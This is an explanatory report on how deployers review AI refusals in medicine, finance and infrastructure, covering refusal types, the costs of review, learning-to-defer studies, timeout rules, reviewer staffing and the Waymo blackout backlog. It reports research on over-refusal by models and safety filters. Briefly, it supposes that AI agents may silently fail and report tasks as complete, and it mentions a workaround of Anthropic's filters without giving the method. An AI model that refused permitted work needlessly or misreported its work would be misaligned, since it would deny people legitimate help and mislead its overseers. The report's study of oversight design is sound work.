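# Human review of AI refusals in medicine, finance and infrastructure

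## What an AI refusal is and what a review can change

An AI refusal is an automated system's decision not to carry out a request. Hospitals, banks and utilities now use AI systems for work in which a refusal can delay a prescription, stop a payment or postpone a repair. In human review, a person (the reviewer) examines the refusal and either upholds or overrides it. If the reviewer overrides it, the refused action goes ahead. Usually one organisation, the developer, makes the system and another, the deployer (the hospital, for instance), uses it in its own work. Which of the two can undo a refusal depends on how the refusal came about.

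### Four kinds of refusal

Four different events look alike to the person using an AI system. In the first, the model itself declines. Many recent AI systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate answers, and the model may respond to a request with a short message that it cannot help. The second is a classifier block, in which a separate filter scans requests or outputs and cuts off the exchange. In the third, the system stops because it is unsure and asks a person. The fourth is an automated denial, in which software makes or recommends a decision against someone's claim or application. Automated denials are older than language models. The examples here are invented.

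| | Hospital | Bank | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model declines | A doctor asks about the highest safe dose of a sedative; the model's answer is that it cannot advise. | A trainer asks how criminals split up payments to hide them; the model declines. | An engineer asks how an intruder might open a substation's breakers; the model declines. |
| Classifier block | A filter stops a toxicology question before the model answers. | A filter stops a fraud team's analysis of a malicious attachment. | A filter stops a request to examine a virus found on a control computer. |
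| System stops and asks | A discharge assistant finds two conflicting allergy records and asks a nurse which is current. | A payment assistant finds two accounts for one supplier and asks which to pay. | A scheduling assistant asks the control room to confirm that a line is dead. |
| Automated denial | An insurer's software rejects the claim for a patient's scan. | Credit software rejects a loan application. | Billing software rejects a household's application for a hardship tariff. |

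Refusals written by the model itself are the hardest to collect for review because they arrive as ordinary text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists them in its documentation as standard text responses, whereas a block by one of its filters carries a marker that a deployer's software can detect. Reviewers will never see the model's own refusals if the deployer sends them only the marked cases.

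Refusals are also hard to count. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental-health support, includes implicit refusals, so a polite change of subject can qualify. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical question answering, counted only answers that declined outright and offered nothing of substance. It found refusal rates between 0 and 0.44 percent for four commercial models across nine languages. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) also counted vague and unusable help. It found a refusal rate of 12.2 percent with three models from 2024, on 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in a competition. The subject matter surely accounts for much of that gap, but the definition accounts for some of it too. A deployer therefore has to choose a definition before it can know how many refusals it has.

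Filters can account for a large share of refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) included 15 prompts that any well-aligned model ought to refuse, and every refusal from the four Anthropic models was a filter block. Deployers can also build their own filters. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, in which a screen checks the clinician's text before it reaches the model and blocks dosing and prescription requests. The screen blocks text only when it detects both a request and a hazard, because a rule based on the hazard alone would also block ordinary case histories that mention a dose. It made no mistakes on 21 test questions, which is a very small sample.

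A clinic that owns such a screen can change the rule, but it can't change a filter that the developer runs. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, puts the developer outside the deployer's authority. The deployer can choose another model, or rely on its contract or the developer's regulatory duties. A hospital reviewer may therefore find a developer's block plainly wrong and still be unable to override it.

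When an AI system stops to ask a question, it has not yet made a decision, so the person who answers supplies a missing fact and does not overrule anything. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) treats asking as an alternative to executing or refusing, and traces the idea to the "reject option", an older machine learning technique in which a program abstains from cases it cannot classify with enough confidence. Asking at the right moment is difficult. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and found that their strategies ranged from asking too much in 52 percent of sessions to never asking. An answer about the goal of a task lost nearly all its value once the agent had done a tenth of the work, while an answer about a missing input stayed useful until about halfway. Questions that the agent could have settled alone can also delay those it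 could not, because they all compete for the same person's attention, a problem that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses mathematically. Waymo's driverless cars have produced a backlog of this kind.

An automated denial affects a patient or customer who has applied for something, whereas a block or a question interrupts somebody's task. The person denied can often demand reasons and appeal. In consumer finance, for example, Chaturvedi and colleagues cite American and European guidance that requires lenders to give specific reasons that the applicant can contest.

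### Wrongful refusal and wrongful release

A wrongful refusal occurs when the system refuses something it should have allowed, and a review can correct it. A wrongful release is an override that lets through something that should have stayed refused, so only a review can cause it. Reviewing refusals cannot catch harmful requests that the system never refused, because those requests don't reach the reviewer.

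Harmless and harmful requests often look the same, so reducing the number of harmful requests a filter misses tends to increase the number of harmless ones it blocks, and vice versa. Anthropic describes this trade-off for the filters on one of its models in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company deliberately set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, and called this extra band a safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones. When researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but caused more false alarms during routine programming.

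Reviewers also have to balance the risk of upholding wrongful refusals against the risk of overturning correct ones. Suppose 1,000 refusals reach a review desk, 900 wrongful and 100 correct. A cautious reviewer overturns 600 of the wrongful refusals and one of the correct ones. A more generous reviewer overturns 850 and eight. The second reviewer corrects 250 more wrongful refusals but also overturns seven more correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

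A reviewer should override a refusal when overriding carries less expected harm than upholding it. Let p be the probability that the request should stay refused, H the harm of a wrongful release and D the harm of a wrongful refusal. Overriding carries an expected harm of p × H, and upholding carries (1 − p) × D, so overriding is better when p is smaller than D / (D + H). If a wrongful release would do 99 times the harm of a wrongful refusal, the reviewer should override only when the chance that the refusal was right is below 1 percent. Reviewers don't know these quantities precisely, but the formula shows which way the threshold should move when either harm changes.

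The trade-off between needless refusals and harmful answers applies to a single system or reviewer with a fixed ability to tell requests apart. Better judgement can reduce both errors. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both in 21 models that anyone can download and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one set of test prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 percent of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30 percent of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both, at 0.80 and 0.16 percent. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found the same lack of relation among 72 models, which on average refused 11.9 percent of harmless instructions.

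Retraining can improve a filter already in use. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten filter diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests in the company's own tests and still generally triggered on harmful content. All this evidence concerns machines and applies to human reviewers only by analogy, but there is good reason to expect that it does apply, because a reviewer who can telephone the ward or look up the requester's role has information that the filter lacked.

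### Fail closed, fail open and fallback

A reviewer may be busy or off shift, so the deployer has to decide beforehand what happens when nobody answers. A process that fails closed keeps the action blocked until somebody answers, while one that fails open lets it go ahead after a set time. Failing closed suits a command that could energise a power line while people are working on it. Failing open might suit an emergency team's request to see a patient's allergy record, where an hour's delay could do more harm than a mistaken disclosure. The weakness of failing open is that when reviews back up, actions go ahead without anyone having approved them, and anyone with a doubtful request can benefit from adding to the backlog.

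A fallback is another way to do the task while the refusal stands, such as a second system, a call to the pharmacist or a paper form. It reduces D in the formula above. If a fallback removes nine tenths of the harm of waiting, the reviewer in the earlier example should override only when the chance that the refusal was right is below about 0.1 percent. Good fallbacks allow strict reviews, and if a deployer has none, its reviewers will be under constant pressure to override refusals.

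Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an automatic form of review, in which a request blocked by a filter goes to another Claude model. For some categories of request, the company recommends no second model, and the refusal stands. If the second model is overloaded, the service skips it and returns the original refusal, so the fallback can be unavailable under heavy load, when a hospital or bank may need it most. The second model may also be weaker in the relevant field. For example, Fable 5's blocked biology questions go to a model with less biological capability.

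Campbell and colleagues point out that a person who meets a refusal can reword the request or do the job by hand, whereas an AI agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. They infer this from how agents work, since their data came from people typing questions. If they are right, failing closed is safe only when the system also alerts someone that it has stopped.

### How reviewing a refusal differs from approving an action

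Much of the writing on human oversight is about approving actions that an AI system proposes, rather than reviewing its refusals. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes the usual form of this approval, a checkpoint where work pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or some other input. If nobody responds at a strict checkpoint, the action doesn't happen, and the same is true of a refusal that fails closed. But a reviewer who agrees with the system at a checkpoint sets the proposed action in motion, while one who agrees with a refusal leaves everything as it was.

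Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, therefore leads people who approve an AI's actions to let bad ones through, but leads people who review its refusals to leave good requests blocked. *SAFETY SENTRY* cites older research in which large numbers of confirmation prompts led to automation bias and alarm fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because there are so many. Those findings apply directly to approvals but only by analogy to refusals.

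A reviewer also faces a requester who wants the action released, has usually explained why, and may well ask again. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people to each rate 18 exchanges with an AI system. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. This is direct evidence of how people react to refusals, but the experiment was online, used general questions and involved no reviewer. It still suggests that a requester's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an override was right.

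Delay mostly harms people outside the review, such as a patient whose treatment is late, a household without power, or the customers of a company under attack (as when log analysis was blocked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models). The people a wrongful release would injure are also absent. A doctor taking part in the review can argue for the patient, but nobody argues for those people unless the deployer assigns someone to do it.

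### The steps of a review

A complete review has seven steps, in order: refusal, notice with reasons, sorting, decision, action, record and audit. When a system refuses a request, it should save the request and its context, because a reviewer cannot judge a refusal from the last line of an exchange alone. The system then notifies the requester that it refused the request, rather than malfunctioned, and explains why. Anthropic's notices include a category, such as cyber or biology, and a sentence of explanation, though some have neither. The company warns that harmless work can trigger most of the categories. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations made people more content with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones.

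Sorting determines which refusals a person reviews, and in what order. The reviewer then upholds or overturns each one, and overturning may take more work. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals in online retail, 19 of which ended in a reversal. Reversals took an average of 4.9 investigative actions, compared with 2.0 in the other cases. The sample is tiny and online retail is at best an analogy, but if the pattern holds for AI refusals, reviewers who are short of time have a reason to uphold them.

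After an override, someone still has to carry out the action. They should first check that it is still appropriate, since a dose that was right at noon may be wrong at four. The record includes who made the decision, what information they used and why they decided as they did. Auditors later review a sample of the records, including those of upheld refusals, because a wrongful refusal that a reviewer upheld will otherwise go unnoticed.

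### Direct evidence and its substitutes

Researchers have studied how often AI systems refuse and how users react, and developers have published descriptions of their filters. There is much less direct evidence about the reviewers. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that studies of human oversight mostly rely on simulated conditions and rarely measure how often people override a system in real use. Many of the works they reviewed call for a human in the loop without stating what that person examines, when, or with what information and authority.

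Older practices have to serve as guides, though none closely matches an AI refusal. Insurers and lenders have long handled appeals against automated denials, hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, banks hold suspicious payments, and industrial plants use interlocks, devices that prevent an operation while conditions are unsafe. In each case, a person can reverse an automatic stop. But an appeal against a denial may take weeks, so it doesn't show how to run a review that must finish in minutes. A drug warning usually leaves the choice to the doctor who set it off, so the requester and reviewer are the same person. An interlock responds to a physical condition such as pressure, which an engineer can check on a gauge, while the reviewer of a blocked toxicology question has to judge how the person asking intends to use the answer.

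## Deciding which refusals to review and what happens meanwhile

Sorting a refusal also means deciding what happens to the request until someone rules on it. Most published work on this step deals with related problems: engineers have described how AI agents should ask permission before they act, and computer scientists have simulated programs that hand difficult cases to experts. None of the work below tested people reviewing AI refusals, so it applies here only by analogy.

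### Locked, reviewable and missing-fact refusals

A deployer can sort refusals by what it would take to release the request. Nobody on duty may override a *locked* refusal. A reviewer may override a *reviewable* one after examining the case. A *missing-fact* refusal occurs only because the request lacks some piece of information, and the system can release the request automatically when that information arrives.

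A refusal should be locked if a mistaken release could kill people or cause irreversible damage, for example by energising a line that still carries a repair crew's safety lock. Refusals are also locked, in practice, when the people on shift have no authority over the rule, as with a developer's own filters and the uses that Anthropic prohibits outright. A tired reviewer on a night shift is badly placed to decide whether a locked rule deserves an exception, but a review board can still change the deployer's own rules later, when no requester is waiting for an answer.

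Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a risk score must not replace a fixed check where a limit is non-negotiable, such as a policy against sending personal data outside an organisation without explicit approval. A score combines many pieces of evidence, so several reassuring signs can outweigh one decisive objection. They would use the score after the fixed check, to decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval.

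Missing-fact refusals require no judgement once the fact is known. If a pharmacy system refuses a child's prescription because the record contains no weight, a reviewer has nothing to decide once a nurse enters the weight and the dose falls within the normal range. But the fact must be true, and if typing "the patient has consented" releases a request, people will learn to type it. Surapani and colleagues describe a related weakness in access rules that depend on a request's purpose or sensitivity. Where the system can't establish these reliably, the rule either refuses too much or relies on descriptions written by the model it is supposed to control. The fact should therefore come from a record that neither the requester nor the model can edit. If the only evidence is somebody's word, a person should review the case.

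Sometimes an AI system refuses a request because a permission is missing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, now includes a "step-up" procedure in which a program starts with narrow permissions and requests more when an action fails for lack of them. A standing permission can work the same way, releasing the request once the user's role is verified.

*Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that controls AI agents by permitting, denying or deferring each action they propose. A person's decision, a timeout or new information can resolve a deferred action. If a person approves the action, the system updates the recorded facts and applies its rules again before the action can run. This is useful for refusals because the rules will still block a locked request that a reviewer approves by mistake.

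Everything else is reviewable, including most questions about what a requester intends. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar order for agents' actions, which is to apply absolute prohibitions first, then approve low-risk actions automatically, and send the rest to a person. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Coarse categories block too many safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. For refusals, the system should check the locked list before it looks for missing facts. Otherwise, supplying a fact could release something that nobody on duty is allowed to release.

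### When a review is worth its cost

The earlier formula compared the expected harm of releasing a request, p × H, with that of refusing it, (1 − p) × D, as though a review were free. A review costs the reviewer's time T, plus the harm W that waiting does if the request was harmless, plus the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes:

cost of review = T + (1 − p) × W + e × [p × H + (1 − p) × D]

Here e is the share of cases the reviewer gets wrong, which for simplicity is the same for harmful and harmless requests. Waiting counts as a loss only for harmless requests because nobody loses anything when a harmful one waits.

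A hypothetical request has a 5 percent chance of being harmful. Releasing it would do 1,000 units of harm if it is harmful, and refusing it would do 40 if it is harmless. The reviewer's time counts as 1 unit, delaying a harmless request does 5 units of harm, and reviewers are wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction. The expected harm is 0.95 × 40 = 38 from refusing and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 from releasing. For review, it is 1 for time, 4.75 for delay, 5 for harmful requests that reviewers release and 3.8 for harmless ones that they block, for a total of 14.55.

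Review loses this advantage if delay does enough harm. The other losses from review add up to 9.8, so the advantage is gone when 0.95 × W reaches 28.2, which happens when the loss from delay (W) is about 29.7. The table shows the effect of changing one number while keeping the others fixed.

| | Refuse | Release | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 38 | 50 | 14.55 | Review |
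| Delay costs 35 | 38 | 50 | 43.05 | Refuse |
| Chance of harm is 0.5 percent | 39.8 | 5 | 10.46 | Release |
| Wrongful release does 100,000 units of harm | 38 | 5,000 | 509.55 | Refuse |

With the original costs, review costs least when p is between about 1.1 and 22.9 percent. Requests below that range are safe enough to release without review, and those above it are so likely to be harmful that a fallible reviewer does more harm than good.

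The last row of the table shows why some refusals should be locked. When a wrongful release is a hundred times worse than a wrongful refusal, even occasional mistakes by reviewers do far more harm than refusing everybody. Review would do less harm only if reviewers released fewer than about 0.6 percent of the harmful requests they saw, assuming they still wrongly blocked 10 percent of the harmless ones.

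A deployer can rarely estimate these quantities accurately for each request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, under which an agent asks a person whenever its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Staff can apply that rule without estimating harms. But it leaves out delay and reviewer error, so it would hold up an urgent, irreversible action even if the action was almost certainly harmless. It seems more practical to apply the formula to whole categories of refusal, using rough figures, and then give the sorting system a simple rule for each category.

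The deployer also needs to know how many cases the rule will send to reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a percentage is not an operating policy unless it comes with the expected number of human cases. Reviewing 5 percent of refusals means 50 reviews a day if the system refuses 1,000 requests a day, and 5,000 if it refuses 100,000. The guide also advises naming the person or role responsible for each decision, because otherwise no one is accountable for the verdict on an escalated case.

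### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* is a group of machine learning methods in which a program learns when to answer and when to pass a case to a person. In 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel criticized the reject option for considering only the program's confidence and ignoring how well the person would do. A case that is hard for the program may be even harder for the reviewer, so their method took human errors into account during training.

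*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to a team with limited time. Without such limits, the best policy sends each case to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly, so one outstanding analyst could end up with the entire queue. The system uses one model to estimate whether an application is fraudulent and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about it. A solver then assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's work, to minimise the expected cost of errors within each analyst's quota. Training requires only one analyst's decision on each past case.

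They tested it on a public set of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The six scenarios differed in how many applications the model flagged and how heavily rejecting an honest customer was penalised. On average, the method reduced the total penalty for errors by 8.4 percent. It did significantly better than the main rival method in five scenarios but no better than assigning cases at random in the sixth.

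In one of the middle scenarios, the cost per 100 cases was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 when cases were assigned at random and 3.4 with the new method. So about half of the saving came from sharing the work with analysts, and the rest from choosing well who got each case. The simulated analysts were formulas that reversed the true answer with a probability that depended on the application. A real team would be harder to predict, and the program would have to estimate its members' reliability from far messier records. Alves and colleagues also point out that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that comparisons remain fair.

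Later studies address other practical limits. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tracks how many cases a person has handled, lets their accuracy vary with that count, and keeps their workload between a lower and an upper limit. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates each decision-maker's ability while the system is running, instead of relying on past records. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the program can request extra information, within a budget, before an expert decides, which resembles the missing-fact class. In one of its training comparisons, a budget of 8,000 requests could cover all four available sources for 2,000 transactions, or one source for each of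 8,000 transactions.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents the model closest to the cost formula, but it also counts the delay that each review causes for the cases behind it. A language model answers each question and gives a confidence level. The program refers the question to an expert only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the extra waiting it creates. As the queue grows, the program refers fewer questions, and when the queue is full, the language model's answer stands. If that answer is a refusal, a full queue has the same effect as failing closed.

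The main simulations assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review and 0.03 per round to each waiting case. The experts had a 35 percent chance of finishing a case in any round. With these figures, the formula never justifies referring an answer that is more than about 69 percent likely to be right, even when no other case is waiting.

The program starts with no reliable estimate of how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it gets evidence only from the questions it refers. If a few early successes make a confidence level look reliable, a naive program stops referring questions at that level and gets no more expert answers that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the program treat accuracy as low until enough expert answers show otherwise. On a set of medical questions, the models' confidence was almost useless as a guide to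 accuracy. Even when all 20 of a model's attempts at a question agreed, the answer was right only 79 percent of the time for the larger of two models and 68 percent for the smaller. Taking the confidence scores at face value produced 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method did. The experts in these simulations never made mistakes, so the results don't show the effect of reviewer error.

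Likewise, a deployer that never reviews a certain category of refusals cannot learn how many of them are wrongful, so its estimate of p will stay where it began. It should send reviewers a few cases from such categories even when, by the cost formula, they aren't worth reviewing.

### What can happen while a case waits

A deployer that sends a refusal to a reviewer must also decide what happens to the request in the meantime. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), a social media platform decides separately whether to take a post down and whether to send it for human review. During a review, a deployer can keep the request blocked, carry out a reversible part of it, use a fallback or release it under supervision.

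Keeping the request blocked is the simplest choice and the safest for actions that nobody can undo, but the action must wait until the review is finished. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the complete request and tells the agent that approval is pending, with an estimated waiting time, so the agent can do other tasks or plan an alternative. After approval, the system resumes from the exact point where it paused, with the same details, so the reviewer's approval applies to the action that runs. Circumstances may have changed by then, and Faramesh's second check would catch some of those changes. A deployer can combine the two methods by freezing the details of the request and still checking the patient's condition or the account balance before acting.

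Carrying out a reversible part of a refused action during review reduces the harm from delay without committing anyone to the full action. A pharmacy can prepare a drug without giving it, a bank can set money aside without sending it, and a utility can send a crew to a substation without switching anything. Luo and Leon-Garcia's system for AI agents has a related option. It can remove sensitive content from a request or reduce a value, then let the altered version proceed. In their supply-chain trials, the system allowed 83 messages to cross the application's boundary, altered 45 and blocked none. A script approved every case sent for human review, so the trials don't show how well or how quickly human reviewers would decide.

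Partial release depends on what the reviewer's screen allows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products, such as ChatGPT Actions, offer only a choice between allowing and denying. Surapani and colleagues recommend also letting the person narrow the request or edit its details. Partial release is poorly suited to disclosing information, because nobody can take back what a recipient has already read.

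*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a fallback for when a provider becomes slow or unreliable. The system checks that the substitute meets current policy and data-location rules, then gives it only the remaining time and money. If every substitute fails, the task goes to a person or stops. This procedure was written for breakdowns and needs care with refusals, because trying systems until one complies amounts to overriding the refusal without a reviewer. A fallback for a locked refusal should achieve the purpose in a different and safer way, such as repairing the line by hand with the power off.

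Release with monitoring suits requests that are probably harmless and that, if harmful, would do damage slowly enough for someone to stop it. A bank might pay a long-standing supplier and examine the payment that afternoon, if it could still recover the money then. In the worked case, monitoring that prevented 85 percent of the harm would reduce H from 1,000 to 150. Releasing would then cost 7.5, plus the cost of monitoring, compared with 10.3 for reviewing the request first. The saving disappears if nobody does the monitoring.

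### Timeouts and deemed approval

Published designs for AI agents mostly leave the timeout rule to the deployer. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an approval that times out leads to "Terminate or Hold", depending on the organisation's configuration. Both fail closed, but a held request can still go ahead if the reviewer answers late, while a terminated one has to start again. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives each human task a deadline, after which it applies a "safe default defined by policy", so the deployer still has to decide what is safe. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation without a time limit, and the action resumes only when someone with higher authority responds. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, fails closed in an emergency by immediately rejecting all of an agent's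 pending reviews when the owner freezes it. OpenAI also advises failing closed.

Some laws take the opposite approach and treat an unanswered application as granted, a rule known as deemed approval. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 generally treats an authorisation as granted when the authority misses its deadline. It lets member countries set a different rule where the public interest justifies it, and it does not cover financial or healthcare services.

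The argument for deemed approval is that it makes the authority bear the consequences of its own slowness. When silence means refusal, an overworked office can leave applications unanswered, and the delay harms the applicant rather than the office. A review desk that fails closed has the same problem. Its managers would quickly hear about a harmful release, but they may not notice the harm of waiting, which falls on patients and customers elsewhere.

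But an ordinary applicant has done nothing to arouse suspicion, while a system has already found some reason to stop a refused request. The chance of harm is therefore likely to be higher for refused requests. Once the deadline passes, review is no longer available and the deployer must either refuse or release the request. In the worked case, the expected loss is 38 from refusing and 50 from releasing, so the process should fail closed. It should fail open only if D rises above about 52.6, which could happen if a patient's condition deteriorates while the case waits.

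Like any process that fails open, deemed approval also means that people with doubtful requests can benefit from a backlog. If this doubled the chance of harm among unanswered cases to 10 percent, D would have to exceed about 111 for failing open to make sense. An unanswered request that goes ahead also leaves no record of anyone's reasons, which makes later mistakes hard to trace.

As a compromise, a deployer might let the AI system make the final decision when no reviewer answers. Alves and colleagues identify a problem with this for programs that learn their task together with the rule for passing cases to people. Training doesn't penalise such a program for mistakes on the cases it passes on, so it performs worst on the cases it would have to decide if reviewers were suddenly unavailable.

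The timeout rule can vary by category. Locked refusals should always stay closed, and a missing-fact refusal should go to a reviewer if the fact doesn't arrive in time. Reviewable refusals can fail open in categories where D is high enough to justify it. Requesters should know the deadline and the default in advance. A doctor who learns at noon that nobody can answer before two o'clock can start on the manual alternative at once.

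## Setting response times and staffing the queue

Requesters can rely on a deadline only if reviewers usually meet it. Most of the method for meeting deadlines comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, which applies to any review desk that fits its assumptions. The most direct evidence comes from an evening in San Francisco when driverless taxis sent their remote staff more questions than the staff could answer. That evidence applies directly to systems that stop for human input, but only by analogy to blocked requests.

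### Working back from the harm

A response-time target is the time within which reviewers must decide a stated share of cases, such as 95 percent within 30 minutes. To set one, a deployer works backwards from when waiting starts to cause harm. Suppose a hospital's system refuses to release a drug that a patient needs in an hour. Notifying the requester and sorting the case take 5 minutes, and after an override a nurse needs 20 minutes to prepare and give the dose. Reviewers must therefore decide within 35 minutes of the case joining the queue, and keeping 5 minutes in reserve makes the target 30 minutes.

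The same calculation shows when to start a fallback. If the case is still undecided after 30 minutes, only 25 minutes remain before the dose is due, so a fallback that takes 40 minutes would have to begin while the review was still going on.

Some delays do harm gradually, so there is no obvious cutoff from which to set a response time. In the earlier worked case, review lost its advantage over refusing once delay did about 29.7 units of harm. At one unit per minute, a review would stop being worthwhile after about half an hour. Where the law sets a deadline for a decision, the response-time target has to fall within it.

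The target should be a percentile because an average can be low even when a few waits are very long. If nine patients each wait 5 minutes for a reviewer's decision and a tenth patient waits 95, the average is 14 minutes. An average is enough only when every extra minute does the same harm, because total harm then depends only on total waiting time.

The right percentage depends on what happens to the late cases. A desk that receives 12 refusals an hour, day and night, handles 288 a day, so a 95 percent target allows about 14 late decisions a day and a 99 percent target allows about three. Once a case has missed the target, deciding it quickly no longer improves the desk's results against it, and managers may prefer to work on cases they can still finish in time. A second limit, such as an hour for every case, gives them a reason to return to late cases.

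### How many reviewers

Once it has a target, the deployer can estimate how many reviewers it needs. The usual tool is the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917 while studying telephone exchanges. It gives the chance that a new case has to wait because every reviewer is busy. It uses four quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the average number of refusals that arrive in an hour.
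- m is the average length of a review, in hours.
- c is the number of reviewers on duty.
- a = λ × m is the workload, which is also the average number of reviewers who are busy at any moment.

The formula works only if c is greater than a:

chance of waiting = X / (S + X)

X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

The exclamation mark means that a number is multiplied by every whole number below it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A second formula gives the chance that a case waits longer than t hours, where exp(x) is the constant 2.718… raised to the power x:

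chance of waiting longer than t = chance of waiting × exp(−(c − a) × t / m)

Suppose 12 refusals arrive in an hour and a review takes 10 minutes on average, so λ is 12, m is 1/6 and a is 2. With four reviewers, X is (16/24) × (4/2) = 1.33 and S is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 = 6.33. The chance of waiting is 1.33 / 7.67, or 17 percent. Multiplying this by exp(−1) gives a 6 percent chance of waiting more than 5 minutes.

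| Reviewers | Cases that wait | Wait over 5 minutes | Average wait | Decided within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 27% | 4.4 minutes | 88% |
| 4 | 17% | 6% | 52 seconds | 94% |
| 5 | 6% | 1% | 12 seconds | 95% |

Three reviewers would be busy only two thirds of the time, but nearly half of the cases would still wait, and one in twenty would wait about 22 minutes or more. Waits are short only when reviewers are often idle, so idle time does not mean the desk has staff to spare. With two reviewers, the workload would equal the desk's capacity, and the queue would tend to grow without limit.

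The last column includes the review as well as the wait. A fifth reviewer barely improves its figures, because by then most late decisions come from long reviews rather than long queues. To improve them further, the deployer would have to shorten the reviews, perhaps by giving reviewers the patient's record alongside the refusal.

### When cases arrive together

If refusals triple to 36 an hour while four reviewers are on duty, the desk can decide only 24 an hour and the backlog grows by 12 an hour. After two hours, 24 cases are in the queue and a new case waits an hour. The desk starts missing its 30-minute target after about 40 minutes, when a new case waits 20 minutes behind eight others and an average review takes another 10. Extra reviewers who need an hour to reach their desks would arrive too late to prevent this.

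Delays also continue after the surge ends. If the surge lasts two hours and arrivals then return to 12 an hour, the four reviewers need another two hours to clear the backlog.

During the surge, when the workload triples, nine reviewers would be enough to keep waits about as short as they normally are with four. Large desks need proportionally less spare capacity, because a busy spell in one part of the work often coincides with a quiet spell in another. Several small hospitals could therefore offer faster reviews by sharing a desk than by each running its own, provided the reviewers know enough about each hospital.

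The formula assumes that refusals arrive at random around a steady average rate, and that one refusal doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that many reviews are short and a few are very long, and that reviewers take cases in order of arrival. These assumptions may be close enough to the truth on an ordinary day.

Response-time targets and staffing plans fail in an emergency. One event can cause hundreds of refusals at once, and each may take longer to review because the situation is unfamiliar. Requesters who get no answer send the same request again, and the event may also keep reviewers from their desks. A deployer that sets staffing from monthly averages will have no warning of these problems.

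### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo was running driverless taxis in the city at the time. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes a car sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Such a request is a refusal that fails closed, because the car waits until somebody answers.

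The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. But the outage also caused a sudden rise in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages.

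In a filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling some cars because its own facilities were losing power. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes before the suspension, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was stopping a fire engine from reaching a fire.

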